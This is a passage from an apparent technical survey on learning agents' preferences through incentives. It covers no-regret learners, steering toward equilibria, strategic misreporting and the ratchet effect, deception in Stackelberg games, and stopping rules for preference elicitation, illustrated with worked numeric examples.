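Because the payments have a fixed total, no action can be far below w unless another is above it, so all of them must be close to w. The rule also prevents the agent from accumulating negative regret. With a cost of 3, the better of the two actions always earns at least 1.5 per round in hindsight, and the agent never earns much more than that.

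If R and D add up to 1,000 after 10,000 rounds, then each average payment is within 0.1 of its target and the designer knows the cost to within 0.2. Four offers to a myopic agent would have narrowed the cost to a range of 0.25.

For an agent with m actions, utilities between 0 and 1 and a regret of at most C√T, the number of rounds needed for a precision of ε is at most proportional to:

(m³ + C²m²) / ε²

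Doubling the precision takes four times as many rounds. No method can avoid this, because an agent that is allowed some regret might behave throughout as if its utilities were slightly different. Zhang, Chen and colleagues proved that reaching a precision of ε takes at least C²/(4ε²) rounds. If C is 1, a precision of 0.01 takes at least 2,500 rounds.

The designer learns only the differences between the agent's utilities, which are enough for designing incentives. These differences are measured in money because the payments are in money.

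### Several agents

If agents affect one another, the designer has to know what each wants in every situation the others might create. Suppose Ann and Bob each choose between a bridge and a tunnel. To learn how much Ann minds sharing the bridge, the designer needs Bob to stay on it. The designer tells Bob to take the bridge and pays him enough to make that clearly worthwhile, while adjusting Ann's payments as before.

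It also sends Ann a signal that means only that she is now being studied. Zhang, Chen and colleagues assume that each agent is a no-regret learner for each signal separately, so anything Ann gained while the designer was studying Bob doesn't offset her regret under the new signal. Without signals, she might have built up such a large reserve of gains by the time her turn came that the designer would learn nothing from her behaviour for a long while.

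Signals can also make it possible to search by raising and lowering a payment, if the designer sends a new signal with each offer. *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (2026) develops such a search, with separate contexts for the tests and extra payments that keep the other agents' behavior fixed. The method relies on agents treating each signal as a fresh start, which is more plausible for software than for commuters.

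The number of rounds grows polynomially with the number of combinations of actions. Ten drivers choosing between two routes have 1,024 combinations, and 20 drivers have over a million, so this approach suits small groups.

### Steering with and without prior knowledge

Learning what agents want is usually a step towards changing what they do. *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2023) already gives a partial solution to this problem for known utilities. Suppose two hunters can catch a stag together, but each has settled for hunting hares alone. The designer promises to compensate either hunter for going after the stag if the other doesn't come. Hunting the stag then becomes the better choice whatever the other hunter does. Once both hunt the stag, the designer owes no compensation and pays only a small bonus.

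The average payment can therefore shrink towards zero, at a rate of about 1/T^(1/4), but the total payment has to keep growing. Learners can accumulate more total regret in longer games, so a designer with any fixed budget can no longer steer them once the game is long enough.

When the designer doesn't know the agents' utilities, Zhang, Chen and colleagues have the designer estimate them first, then calculate the best combination of recommendations and payments under which no agent would gain by disobeying. The designer adds a little to each payment to allow for errors in the estimates. Let F* be the best average result, after payments, that any such combination can achieve. Over T rounds, a designer that starts without knowing the utilities averages at least F* minus a term that shrinks like 1/T^(1/4). Against some no-regret learners, even a designer that knows the game exactly can't average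 more than F* plus a term that shrinks like 1/√T.

Knowing the agents' objectives in advance is therefore worth almost nothing per round in a long enough game, but it may be worth a lot in a short one, because the formulas omit factors that grow with the size of the game.

Progress is slower in very large populations. *Steering No-Regret Agents in MFGs under Model Uncertainty* (2025) uses payments to cancel out the agents' estimated rewards, so that those rewards no longer pull the population away from the designer's target. Its upper limits on the total shortfall and the total payments grow roughly like T^(5/6), where T is the length of the game. The game must therefore be a million times longer for the limits on the averages to fall to a tenth.

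### What the payments buy and what they cost

The two main results seem to conflict, since one rules out learning the preferences of an arbitrary no-regret learner and the other shows how to do it. They differ partly because they make different assumptions about the agent's regret. Zhang, Chen and colleagues assume that it never exceeds C√T. The impossibility theorem allows any regret whose average per round goes to zero, and its proof adapts the learner to the designer's strategy. A designer who knows no bound on the agent's regret also wouldn't know how long to keep adjusting its payments.

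But payments can reveal preferences that play alone can't. In game 1 the agent goes right whatever the designer plays, so the designer can't tell from its choices how strongly it prefers right. The payment needed to make it go left would reveal the strength of that preference. Payments can also offset an advantage that one action has built up in the past, whereas a designer without them needs ever longer tests to outweigh it. This is why Zhang, Chen and colleagues' designer needs only polynomially many rounds, while Brown and colleagues' may need exponentially many.

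The designer has to pay for this in nearly every round. Zhang, Chen and colleagues show that in some games the smallest possible total payment grows in proportion to the number of rounds needed for learning. In their example, one agent prefers an action that makes the other agents' payoffs independent of their own choices. In every round in which the designer wants to learn about the others, it has to pay this agent not to take that action.

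In the running example, suppose every cost from 2 to 6 is equally likely. Without learning, the designer's best offer is 6, which earns it 4 per task. If it knew the cost, it would earn 6 on average. While it is learning, the agent does the task only about half the time, because the designer keeps cutting the payment for whichever action the agent favours. If the cost is 3, the designer pays 4.5 for a task worth 10 to it in half of the rounds, and pays 1.5 in the other half even though the agent doesn't do the task. It earns 2 per round on average, and this average is the same for every other cost in the range.

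Each round of learning therefore yields 2 less than the safe offer, and each later round yields at most 2 more. Learning this way is worthwhile only if it takes less than half of all the rounds. If learning takes 10,000 rounds, the designer should start only if it expects to need the agent for more than 20,000 rounds in total.

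## When the agent gains by misleading the designer

In the running example, a low-cost agent gains 4 by claiming that its cost is 6, so the designer should expect it to lie if asked for its cost. An agent whose cost really is 6 gives the same answer, so the designer learns nothing by asking.

Trying out offers also fails if the agent thinks ahead. With ten tasks and a myopic agent, the designer could offer a bonus of 2, raise it to 6 after a refusal, and earn 62.4 on average. But a low-cost agent that understands this plan will refuse the first offer. It loses nothing by refusing, since a bonus of 2 only covers its cost, and it then gains 4 on each of the other nine tasks. The designer loses the first task and pays 6 for each of the rest, whatever the agent's cost.

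| Plan for ten tasks | Average total, myopic agent | Average total, patient strategic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Start at 2, move to 6 if refused | 62.4 | 36 |
| Always offer 2 | 48 | 48 |
| Always offer 6 | 40 | 40 |

The attempt to learn leaves the designer worse off than either fixed bonus.

### The No Learning Theorem

Sellers have the same problem when they deal with one buyer repeatedly. Suppose a seller offers a buyer one item per round. The item is always worth the same to the buyer, but the seller has only a prior over that value. A well-known result that Albert and colleagues call the No Learning Theorem shows that no policy that reacts to the buyer's past decisions earns more on average than charging the best single price in every round. The seller therefore gains nothing by trying to find the value by raising the price after each purchase and lowering it after each refusal.

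The theorem assumes that the seller announces its whole pricing policy in advance, keeps to it, and can charge any price. It also assumes that the buyer's value never changes and that the buyer cares about later rounds as much as the seller does. If the buyer's value changes over time, the best policy may depend on past purchases, as Marco Battaglini showed in 2005.

The proof turns any pricing policy for T rounds into a scheme for a single round. The seller asks the buyer for his value and works out which purchases a buyer with that value would make under the policy. The seller then picks one of the T rounds at random and carries out that round's outcome. The buyer has no reason to lie, because the purchases calculated from his true value are the best ones for him. He also can't lose by taking part, since he could refuse every offer under the policy. The scheme's average revenue equals the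 policy's average revenue per round. In 1981, Roger Myerson proved that no scheme of this kind earns more on average than the best single price, so no pricing policy earns more per round either.

The same argument applies to the running example. Under any plan, a high-cost agent does some share q of the tasks, and the designer has to pay it at least 6 for each. A low-cost agent can copy this behaviour and gain an average of 4q per task, so the designer has to let it gain at least that much. This lowers the designer's average payoff by 0.6 × 4q = 2.4q, while the work of high-cost agents adds only 0.4 × 4q = 1.6q. The designer therefore does best with q = 0, which means always offering 2. If high-cost agents were in the majority, the designer would do best with q = 1, always offering 6.

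### The ratchet effect

Even the plan of always offering 2 requires commitment. If low-cost agents accept the first offer, the designer can infer from a refusal that the cost is 6, and it will want to raise its offer. A low-cost agent that expects this will refuse too.

Suppose there are two tasks and the designer can't commit to its offers in advance. A low-cost agent that accepts the first offer reveals its cost and will get only 2 for the second task. If it refuses, it can pass for a high-cost agent and get 6. It is therefore sure to accept the first offer only if that offer is at least 6, which a high-cost agent would also accept. The designer can do no better than offer 6 for the first task and 2 for the second, which earns it 4 + 4.8 = 8.8 on average. If it could commit to offering 2 both times, it would get 9.6. A designer that kept no record of the agent's first response would also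 get 9.6, because it would have no reason to change its offer.

In the 1980s, Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, and later Laffont and Tirole, analysed this ratchet effect in two-period models. Around the same time, Baron and Besanko showed that a regulator that can commit gains nothing from the first period's information if a firm's cost stays the same.

A designer that deals with many agents may be able to make its promises believable. *Turning the Ratchet* (2024) models a principal that is tempted to exploit agents who have already revealed their types. If it did, the remaining agents would stop revealing theirs, so it holds back. The best contracts in the model give agents more of their information rent early on. Agents reveal either everything in the long run or nothing, depending on how the value of future information compares with the gain from exploiting what the principal already knows.

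### Pretending to have different preferences

Agents can also mislead a designer that sets patrols or rules instead of payments. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games*, by Gan, Xu and colleagues, describes a ranger who can patrol only one of two conservation areas at a time. A poacher's gains depend on black-market prices, which the ranger doesn't know, and the ranger considers the poacher equally likely to be type A or type B.

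| | Area 1 | Area 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Type A's gain if the ranger is elsewhere | 3 | 1/3 |
| Type B's gain if the ranger is elsewhere | 1 | 1 |
| Either type's loss if the ranger is there | 1 | 1 |
| Ranger's payoff for stopping an attack | 1 | 0.99 |
| Ranger's payoff for missing an attack | −1 | −1 |

If the ranger knows that the poacher is type A, the ranger does best to spend three quarters of his time in area 1. Both areas are then worth 0 to the poacher, who by the usual convention attacks area 1, and the ranger gets 0.5 on average. Against type B, the ranger does best to split his time evenly, and gets 0.

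If poachers respond honestly, the ranger can tell the types apart by spending 60% of his time in area 1, because type A will attack area 1 and type B will attack area 2. But a type A poacher can attack area 2 instead. This attack earns him −0.2 rather than 0.6, a loss of 0.8. The ranger then takes him for type B and splits his time evenly, so each later attack on area 1 earns the poacher 1 instead of 0.

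Gan and colleagues solve this by making the imitation unattractive. The ranger still splits his time almost evenly against a supposed type B, but spends very slightly more of it in area 1, so that a real type B prefers to attack area 2. A type A poacher who wants to pass for type B must also attack area 2, which loses him a third of a point on average, so he prefers to respond honestly. The ranger averages about 0.25 over the two types, compared with 0 if he uses the best single patrol against both.

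This works only if the poacher has to keep behaving like the type he pretends to be. Gan and colleagues assume that he does, and that the ranger has a complete list of types. When there are many types, no fast algorithm can come close to the best set of responses unless P = NP. The problem becomes tractable if the designer can also randomize over its strategies and requires that honesty be best for every type.

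An agent that can pretend to have any preferences is more dangerous. For example, suppose a landlord can be strict or lenient with a tenant. The landlord gains 1 if he is strict and the tenant stays, and nothing otherwise. Staying is worth 1 to the tenant under a lenient landlord and 0 under a strict one, while leaving is worth 0.1 either way. A landlord who knows this will be strict 90% of the time, and the tenant will stay. If the tenant convinces him that leaving is worth 1, the landlord will expect to keep the tenant only if he is always lenient. The tenant's payoff then rises from 0.1 to 1, and the landlord's falls from 0.9 to 0.

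The payoffs in this example come from *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games*, by Birmpas, Gan and colleagues. They proved that a follower who knows the leader's payoffs can bring about any outcome that gives the leader at least its maximin value, and can quickly calculate which false preferences serve him best. In the worst case, then, a designer that learns from the agent's responses gets no more than its maximin strategy would guarantee.

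*Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2023) showed that an agent can find its best lie without knowing the designer's payoffs in advance, by reporting various false preferences and observing how the designer responds. The number of reports needed grows only polynomially with the size of the game. The designer must take each report as coming from a new agent, which is plausible on a website where one person can open many accounts. The earlier *Optimal Private Payoff Manipulation against Commitment in Extensive-form Games* (Chen, Deng and Li, 2022) extended the analysis of false reports to games with several moves in a row, and mentions online shoppers who change credit cards to avoid personalised prices.

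Deception sometimes helps both sides. In a prisoner's dilemma, both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each gains by defecting, whatever the other does. If the follower convinces the leader that he likes mutual cooperation and then behaves accordingly, the leader can safely commit to cooperating. Gan and colleagues give an example in which this raises both payoffs from −2 to −1.

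### Knowledge the designer cannot use

*Is Knowledge Power?* (Ananthakrishnan, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a designer could overcome these tricks with a clever enough learning method. It lets both players choose a method for the entire repeated game and looks for equilibria, meaning pairs of methods that neither player would want to change in the long run.

A player who knows the game perfectly can always get at least its Stackelberg value in some equilibrium. The other player sometimes can't get its own Stackelberg value in any equilibrium, even with unlimited rounds and very accurate initial information.

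The proof uses two games that differ only in the informed player's payoffs. The uninformed player wants one outcome in game 1 and another in game 2. But the informed player prefers the first outcome in both games, so it would behave the same way in game 2 as in game 1.

The uninformed player may still learn which game it is playing, because in some equilibria the informed player's behaviour eventually reveals it. But if the uninformed player used this knowledge to claim its full Stackelberg value, the informed player would switch to a method that never revealed the game.

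Information from outside the game doesn't have this problem. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that a player can reach its Stackelberg value if it receives independent signals that become more accurate over time. In the running example, the former employer is an outside source of this kind. Perfect information was worth only 1.6 in total when the agent was myopic and the designer could change the bonus after each task. When the agent is patient and strategic, it is worth 1.6 per task, or 16 for ten tasks. The former employer's answer is worth 8 and costs only 0.5. A designer that expects the agent to mislead it should therefore be willing to pay much more for outside information.

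When neither player knows the game fully, the player who starts with better information may end up worse off. Play can reveal more to the other player, who then becomes the better informed of the two.

### Games in which learning helps

Albert and colleagues argue that a designer can usually learn something useful even from a fully strategic agent, and that pricing is an exception. One of their examples works like a game in which an inspector visits either the north market or the south market each day. A trader can sell in only one of them, and the inspector doesn't know which. When the trader goes to the market where he can sell, he earns 1 if the inspector is at the other market and 0.5 if the inspector is there too. He earns nothing at the market where he can't sell. The inspector gains 1 whenever they are both at the same market.

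If both kinds of trader are equally likely, the inspector averages 0.5 per day by guessing. Asking the trader doesn't help, because a northern trader would claim to be southern to keep the inspector in the south, and a southern trader would do the reverse. Albert and colleagues show that no single-round scheme of questions can raise the inspector's average above 0.5.

But the inspector can do better by going each day to the market where he saw the trader the day before. A trader who goes to the wrong market to mislead him loses at least 0.5 that day and gains at most 0.5 the next. The trader can't gain overall, and he will lose if the inspector occasionally picks a market at random. The inspector's average therefore approaches 1. All of this improvement comes from learning, because an inspector who knew the trader's type would go to the same market every day.

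(Albert and colleagues' own policy is slightly different and doesn't quite work. Their inspector starts in the north and moves south for good after seeing the trader there once. If there are more than two days, a northern trader gains by spending the first day in the south.)

More generally, learning is certain to help, given enough rounds, if some group of types responds to the designer's best single strategy differently from all the other types, and the designer would prefer another strategy against that group. The designer can play its best single strategy until the last round, then switch to the strategy that suits the group, but only if the agent has responded as a member of the group would in every earlier round. An agent outside the group would have to choose a worse action many times to benefit from the switch once.

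Pricing doesn't meet this condition, because some type of buyer is always indifferent at the best single price. In the running example, a low-cost agent loses nothing by refusing a bonus of 2, so it can imitate a high-cost agent indefinitely.

Albert and colleagues then asked how common the condition is. They considered games in which the payoffs of each type of agent are random and independent, and no action is always best for the designer. As the number of types grows, it becomes unlikely that any strategy gets the same response from all of them. The probability that the condition fails shrinks at least in proportion to one over the number of types, so the probability that learning helps approaches one. They also counted how many of 100 random games met the condition when the designer had five actions:

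| Actions available to the agent | 2 types | 3 types | 4 types | 5 types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40 | 53 | 65 | 71 |
| 10 | 56 | 85 | 90 | 94 |
| 15 | 73 | 91 | 95 | 98 |

These numbers are lower limits, because learning can also help in games that don't meet the condition. For example, suppose a buyer values an item at 8, 35 or 96 with equal probability, but the seller can charge only 22, 40 or 61. The best fixed policy is to choose randomly between 22 and 61, with odds that make the average price 35, and have the buyer accept or refuse before the draw. This earns 23.3 per round. Over two rounds, the seller can do better by charging 61 first and using the random price only after a refusal. A buyer who values the item at 96 gains 70 by paying 61 in both rounds, but only 61 by refusing first and then accepting the random price, so he accepts immediately. The seller earns 26.2 per round,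 less than the 32 it would average if it could charge 96.

The result for random games guarantees only that learning brings some gain, which may be tiny if it comes entirely from the last round. In simulations with two types, ten actions for the designer and five for the agent, the designer's average payoff rose from 0.90 with one round to 0.96 with four. Part of this increase came from commitment alone, since a designer can promise a better round later in return for cooperation now. Computing the best policy took about an hour for four rounds and didn't finish within three hours for five. A simpler policy that adapts only to the first three responses did just as well in the cases where the researchers could compare the two.

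Albert and colleagues also compared learning with the best single-round scheme that gives each type a reason to answer honestly. If the designer can make honesty strictly better for every type, the best policy that asks no questions may fall short of this scheme, but the gap per round shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T. In the inspector's case, that policy does far better than the scheme. Giving a false answer doesn't in itself reduce the agent's payoff, but taking a misleading action may, so learning from actions can work better than asking.

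Random games are a poor model of wages and prices. Every worker wants higher pay and every buyer wants a lower price, so all types would like to pretend to be the type that gets the best terms. In random games, types want different things from the designer and often gain nothing by imitating one another. Learning from a strategic agent is therefore more promising for designing patrols, schedules and rules than for designing bonuses.

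### Average and worst-case aims

The positive result also depends on what the designer maximises. Balseiro, Kim and Russo found in 2021 that a designer can't improve on the best fixed scheme by reacting to the past if it wants the best worst-case payoff over a set of possible distributions of the agent's preferences. Albert and colleagues' setting satisfies the same assumptions, apart from the designer's aim. Their designer maximises its average payoff under a prior, so a large gain against some types can make up for a small loss against others. A worst-case designer can't use gains against other types to offset a loss against the types it most worries about.

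In the running example, a maximin designer offers 6 and is sure to earn 4. If it learned that the cost was 2, it could earn 8. But learning the cost wouldn't raise the amount it could guarantee beforehand, because the cost might turn out to be 6.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues' negative result is also a worst case in that it shows only that some bad games exist. Their players choose their methods simultaneously, so neither can commit first. They also compare the designer with one that knows the game, while Albert and colleagues ask only whether the designer can beat its best single strategy. A designer may therefore gain from learning in most games and still do worse than it would have with full knowledge.

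### Impatient agents

An agent that cares less about later tasks will give up less now to mislead the designer. Suppose a low-cost agent in the running example gives each task 0.9 times the weight of the one before. The designer offers 2.17 for each of the first 30 tasks. If the agent refuses all 30, the designer offers 6 from then on; otherwise the offer stays at 2.17. The agent gains 0.17 per task if it accepts from the start. If it refuses the first 30, it gains 4 per task, but only from the 31st task. Because 0.9³⁰ is about 0.042, the agent values this slightly less than a gain of 0.17 on every task, so it accepts from the start.

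A high-cost agent refuses 30 times and then works for 6. Over 1,000 tasks, a patient designer earns an average of 6.25 per task, compared with 4.8 if it always offered 2 and 6.4 if it knew the agent's cost. If the low-cost agent were perfectly patient, the designer would have to start by offering almost 6 to keep it from holding out for more.

Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed (2013), in *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers*, studied this for online advertising, where the same company may buy thousands of slots a day from one seller. Advertisers are often in a hurry because someone who has just looked at a product is worth reaching now, and an advert for a film is almost worthless long after its release.

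Amin and colleagues first show that ordinary no-regret pricing gives a false sense of success. If a buyer values a slot at 1 but refuses any price above 0.1, the seller learns to charge less than that. In hindsight, no fixed price would have earned more, because the buyer refused all the higher ones. They therefore compare the seller's revenue with what an honest buyer would have paid.

Their simplest method, for a buyer whose value never changes, is to start at the highest possible price and lower it by a small fraction after each refusal. With 10,000 rounds, the cut is about 1%. A buyer who discounts by 0.9 per round has an effective horizon of about ten rounds, which is the sum of the weights he gives to present and future rounds. One more refusal makes each later purchase about 1% cheaper, which saves him roughly 10% of the price in total. So he will buy once the price is about 9% below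 his value, because skipping a purchase would then lose him more than he would save on later ones.

If the buyer's value is half the maximum price, the seller provably loses at most about 41% of what an honest buyer would have paid over 10,000 rounds, and at most about 4% over a million. The seller doesn't need to know how impatient the buyer is. When the buyer's value varies from round to round, Amin and colleagues use separate test periods, long enough that a buyer who lied throughout them would lose more than he could gain afterwards.

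Every pricing method depends on the buyer being impatient. If prices and values are between 0 and 1, any method loses at least a twelfth of the buyer's effective horizon against some buyer. If the buyer is perfectly patient, that horizon is the whole game, so the seller's average loss per round never shrinks to zero.

In *Learning to Design Information* (Li and Lin, 2025), the designer uses delay to learn about an agent it influences with information instead of payments. In one example, a platform charges a business customer for the text that a language model processes. For each request, the platform has some idea of whether the model will succeed, and it can either recommend going ahead or admit that it probably can't help. It earns more if the customer goes ahead, but the customer wants to pay only for a good solution. The customer's trust in a recommendation depends on how likely they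 already thought success was, which the platform doesn't know.

The platform can learn this belief by halving the range of values it could take. It recommends going ahead on some requests it expects to fail, just often enough that a customer whose belief is in the middle of the range would be indifferent between following the recommendation and ignoring it. The customer's response then shows which half contains their actual belief.

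To discourage false responses, the platform keeps the same policy for a fixed number of rounds and ignores what the customer does in them. If the customer discounts by 0.9 per round and can gain at most 1 in each, waiting 65 rounds reduces the possible benefit of a false response to about 0.01. The platform must ignore responses during the wait because one near the end would otherwise affect its policy almost immediately. The customer may still mislead the platform when nearly indifferent, but this causes only a small error in the estimate. Finally, the platform makes its recommendations slightly more reliable than the estimate requires, to leave a margin for error.

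Total regret then grows at most in proportion to (log T)². Going from 1,000 rounds to 1,000,000 multiplies this bound by four, so the bound on average regret per round falls by a factor of 250. Li and Lin prove the same rate when regret is measured against a stronger benchmark, a platform that knows the customer's belief and can reward cooperation now with better information later. But they show that for any learning method, some perfectly patient customer causes regret that grows in proportion to T. Their proof treats the platform's problem as a sale in which the customer's belief is the buyer's value, so the platform faces the same obstacle as in the No Learning Theorem.

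### Paying for honest answers

If the agent is patient, the designer can instead write rules that make honesty the agent's best choice. Gan and colleagues proved that the best such rules are never worse for the designer than its best single strategy. These rules are better for the designer in their poaching example, but no better in the running example. There, the designer would have to let a low-cost agent gain as much as it could by lying, which means giving up more than the honest answer is worth.

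Honesty is also harder to ensure when the designer asks several people in turn. Under some rules for allocating goods or places, nobody can gain by misstating their preferences if everyone answers at once. Schummer and Velez (2021), in *Sequential Preference Revelation in Incomplete Information Settings*, found that people may have a reason to lie under the same rules if they answer one after another. This happens when an honest answer would mislead later respondents about what other people want. They identify conditions that rule the problem out, but a designer can also avoid it by collecting all the answers before revealing any.

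### When the designer is better off knowing less

Free information can't hurt a designer if the agent would behave the same way regardless, because the designer can ignore it. But an agent may change its behaviour if it doubts that the designer will ignore the information. This is why the designer without a record of the agent's first response earned 0.8 more than the designer with one.

Close monitoring can have a similar effect. In *Learning from Manipulable Signals* (2020), an agent can pay to make its performance look better than it is, while the principal decides whether to continue the relationship. Very precise monitoring gives the agent more reason to inflate its results, so some noise in the measurements may help the principal learn. When the agent is extremely patient, the principal learns nothing useful, because a bad agent will inflate its results as much as it needs to keep up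 its reputation.

In *Mechanism Design with Endogenous Principal Learning* (Clark and Li, 2024), the designer does better with partial information even though it learns about its own profits, not about the agent. A supplier sells either an old or a new product to a manufacturer at a fixed price. The old product is worth −2 to the manufacturer and the new one 1, so the manufacturer will sign a contract only if it expects to get the new product often enough. The supplier earns 10 from the old product and either 3, 9 or 20, all equally likely, from the new one. It can find out which for free before it delivers.

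If the supplier learns the exact figure, it will want to deliver the old product whenever the figure is 3 or 9. The manufacturer wouldn't sign a contract that allowed this, but the supplier can instead promise to deliver the new product half the time in these two cases, which is just enough for the manufacturer to agree. The supplier then earns 12 on average.

Suppose the supplier instead arranges to learn only whether the figure is 3. If it isn't, the new product will earn 14.5 on average, so the supplier is willing to deliver it. It delivers the old product only when the figure is 3. The manufacturer breaks even on average, so it signs, and the supplier earns 13.

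The supplier's problem disappears if it can also adjust its prices. It can cut the old product's price by 2 and raise the new one's by 1. Even if it knows the exact figure, it then prefers to deliver the new product whether that figure is 9 or 20, and it again earns 13. Clark and Li prove that full information is always compatible with the best possible contract when payments are flexible and what the principal learns affects neither the agent's preferences nor the principal's beliefs about them.

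## When to stop if the best achievable outcome is unknown

A designer learning about an agent has to decide when it knows enough to stop. Ideally, it would stop once its current design is nearly as good as the best possible one. But how good the best design is depends on the agent's objective, which the designer is still learning.

Suppose the agent's cost in the running example could be anything from 2 to 6, and the agent has accepted a bonus of 4. The designer earns 6 per task. If the cost is 4, the designer can't earn more, but if the cost is 2, it could earn 8. The agent accepts the bonus in both cases, so its behavior doesn't show which is true. A stopping rule therefore has to compare the current result with something other than the best achievable result, such as an average under the prior, a worst case or a target.

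### When the next question costs more than it is worth

A designer with a prior can recalculate the value of each question after every answer and stop when no question is worth asking. Vendrov and colleagues suggest using this value to decide when to end elicitation, but they look only one question ahead.

Suppose the agent in the running example has had many former employers. Each is right about the agent's cost 80% of the time, independently of the others, and charges 0.1 for an answer. The first answer is worth 0.8, so the designer buys it.

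If the answer is "high", the probability of a low cost falls to 27% and the designer plans to offer 6. Another answer is then worth about 0.29, so the designer should ask again.

If the answer is "low", the probability rises to 86%. One more answer would then have no value, because even a "high" would only bring the probability back to 60%, and the designer would still offer 2. A designer that looks only one question ahead therefore stops asking.

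But two more answers are worth about 0.23. If both are "high", the designer raises its bonus to 6. This happens with a high-cost agent 9.1% of the time and with a low-cost agent 3.4% of the time, so the average gain is 4 × (0.091 − 0.034). The designer pays for the second answer only if the first is "high", so it expects to spend about 0.13. Continuing is therefore worth 0.1 after costs, and the one-step rule stops too early.

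The one-step rule earns the designer 5.73 on average after paying for answers. The best rule, which earns 5.89, is to keep buying answers until there are two more "low" answers than "high" ones, or three more "high" than "low". If each answer cost 0.5, as in the earlier example, under both rules the designer would buy one answer and stop.

A designer can often avoid planning the whole sequence of questions. The designer should buy the next answer if it alone is worth more than its price, and stop if even perfect information is worth less than that price. After one "low", perfect information is worth 0.57, so the designer should stop if an answer's price is 0.6. At a price of 0.1, neither rule applies, and the designer has to look further ahead.

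### When the worst-case regret is small enough

A designer without a prior can stop learning when its minimax regret, the smallest worst-case shortfall it can guarantee, falls below some tolerance. It then knows that the best achievable outcome can't be much better than what it can already get, even though it doesn't know how good that best outcome is.

If the agent's cost is between 2 and 6, three honest answers about whether it is above the midpoint of the remaining range will narrow the range to a width of 0.5. The designer can then offer the top of the range and lose at most 0.5. How much loss the designer tolerates should depend on the cost of further questions. Learning is never worth more than the minimax regret, so the designer should certainly stop once the next question would cost more than that.

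*Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (Braziunas and Boutilier, 2012) applies this rule to software that helps people choose products. One simulation, about renting a car, had 26 attributes, about 61 billion possible configurations and 378 unknown numbers describing the customer's preferences. Minimax regret fell from 0.30 to 0.05 in fewer than 40 questions, even when each question concerned only a few attributes. It reached zero only if the software also asked about complete cars, which people find harder to answer, so software that asked only the easier questions and insisted on zero regret would never have stopped.

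The guarantee also depends on the answers being correct. Suppose the designer in the running example knows that the cost is either 2 or 6, and treats a former employer's answer as certain. Its calculated regret drops to zero after one answer, so it stops asking, but it still loses 0.8 on average compared with knowing the cost.

Bourdache, Perny and Spanjaard (2020), in *Bayesian preference elicitation for multiobjective combinatorial optimization*, allow for mistakes by averaging regret over the designer's current beliefs. For each option x and each rival y, they calculate how much better y would be on average, counting zero wherever x is better. The regret of x is its largest such figure, and the designer stops when the option with the smallest regret falls below a threshold, such as a percentage of the initial value. (The threshold can be slightly too forgiving, because x competes with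 one rival at a time, while a designer with perfect information could choose a different rival in each case.)

An experiment compared two methods on 50 simulated problems in which a simulated person had to pack the best selection from 100 items, judged by five criteria. About 24% of the person's answers were wrong. The method that treated every answer as correct stopped after fewer questions, but its recommendation never achieved more than 94% of the best possible value, and in three quarters of the problems it achieved 90% or less. The method that allowed for wrong answers reached at least 95% in three quarters of the problems from the sixth question on.

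### Finding a good design and proving that it is good

A designer may find an excellent design long before it can rule out a better one. Regan and Boutilier (2012) measured this delay in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*. Their software had to choose a policy for a user, given only a range for each of the user's rewards. It could prompt the user to say whether a particular reward was above the midpoint of its range.

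To choose a question, the software multiplied the width of each reward's range by how often that reward would come up. It did this for both the policy it currently recommended and the rival policy that caused the largest regret. A reward that neither policy would ever collect therefore scored zero, even if it was very uncertain.

In 20 random problems with 50 unknown rewards each, the software found a near-optimal policy after fewer than 50 questions on average. It needed up to twice as many, but still fewer than 100, to reduce minimax regret to zero, which proved that its policy was optimal.

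The researchers knew when the policy had become near-optimal because they had generated the user's true rewards themselves, but the software could not detect this. The later questions improved its policy very little and mostly served to establish the guarantee. A designer that has dealt with many similar agents might reasonably skip them and stop after the number of questions that was usually enough before, but doing so with an unfamiliar agent would be risky.

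Shah and Yu (2026), in *The Art of Calling the Winner by Asking Just Enough Questions*, study methods that determine who won an election by repeatedly asking voters for their next favourite candidate. They divide the number of questions a method asks by the smallest number that, in hindsight, could have proved who won.

If the candidate with the most first choices wins, the simplest way to find the winner is to ask all the voters for their first choice. With 100 voters, that takes 100 questions, when 51 might have been enough if the answers were identical. The method therefore asks up to about twice as many questions as necessary. No method can guarantee a lower ratio, because a questioner can hear one name from half of the voters and another from almost all the rest, and still not know who has won.

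Proving who won can take many more questions under other voting rules. In a Borda count, a voter's last choice gets no points, the second-to-last gets one, and so on. Suppose there are ten candidates and 101 voters. Fifty voters rank Ann first and Bea second, fifty rank Bea first and Ann second, and the last voter puts Ann ninth and Bea tenth. If the questioner asks everyone for their first choice, then their second, and so on, it takes 909 questions to find out that Ann has won. But after the second round, only Ann and Bea can win, and 100 voters have already ranked both. A questioner that then asks only the last voter needs 209 questions in total.

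Shah and Yu's method drops such voters automatically. They proved that its ratio grows no faster than m^(2/3) for m candidates, and that another method lowers this bound to √m. For voting rules that always elect any candidate who would beat every other head to head, the ratio has to grow in proportion to m. Similarly, once only a few designs could still be the best, an incentive designer should ask only questions that distinguish between them.

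### When no large improvement is possible

A designer that learns by trying out incentives can use its best result so far to decide when to stop. In Zhang and Parkes's guess-and-eliminate method, the designer chooses a tolerance, κ, and stops when no incentive within its budget would improve on that result by κ or more under any set of rewards that fits the agent's behaviour.

Suppose an agent in the running example has accepted a bonus of 4 and refused 3, so its cost is between 3 and 4. The designer earns 6 per task and could earn almost 7 if the cost is just above 3. If κ is 1, the designer stops, because the largest possible improvement is less than 1. If κ is 0.5, it offers a bonus of 3.5. Whether or not the agent accepts, the largest possible improvement is then less than 0.5, so the designer stops.

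Zhang and Parkes prove that the process always ends. In each round, the designer guesses the agent's rewards and offers an incentive that should make the desired behaviour better for the agent than any alternative by at least a small margin, ε. There are then two possibilities:

- The agent does something unexpected. The guess must be wrong, and so must every set of rewards very close to it, because the incentive would have worked for those as well. The agent's rewards are bounded, so the designer can rule out only a finite number of such neighbourhoods before none are left.
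- The agent behaves as expected. The best result so far then rises by at least κ. If it can't rise by more than 4 in total and κ is 0.5, this can happen at most eight times.

The agent's true rewards are never ruled out, so the final result is within κ of the best that any affordable incentive could achieve with a margin of ε. The guarantee doesn't cover incentives that work by a smaller margin, which might be better.

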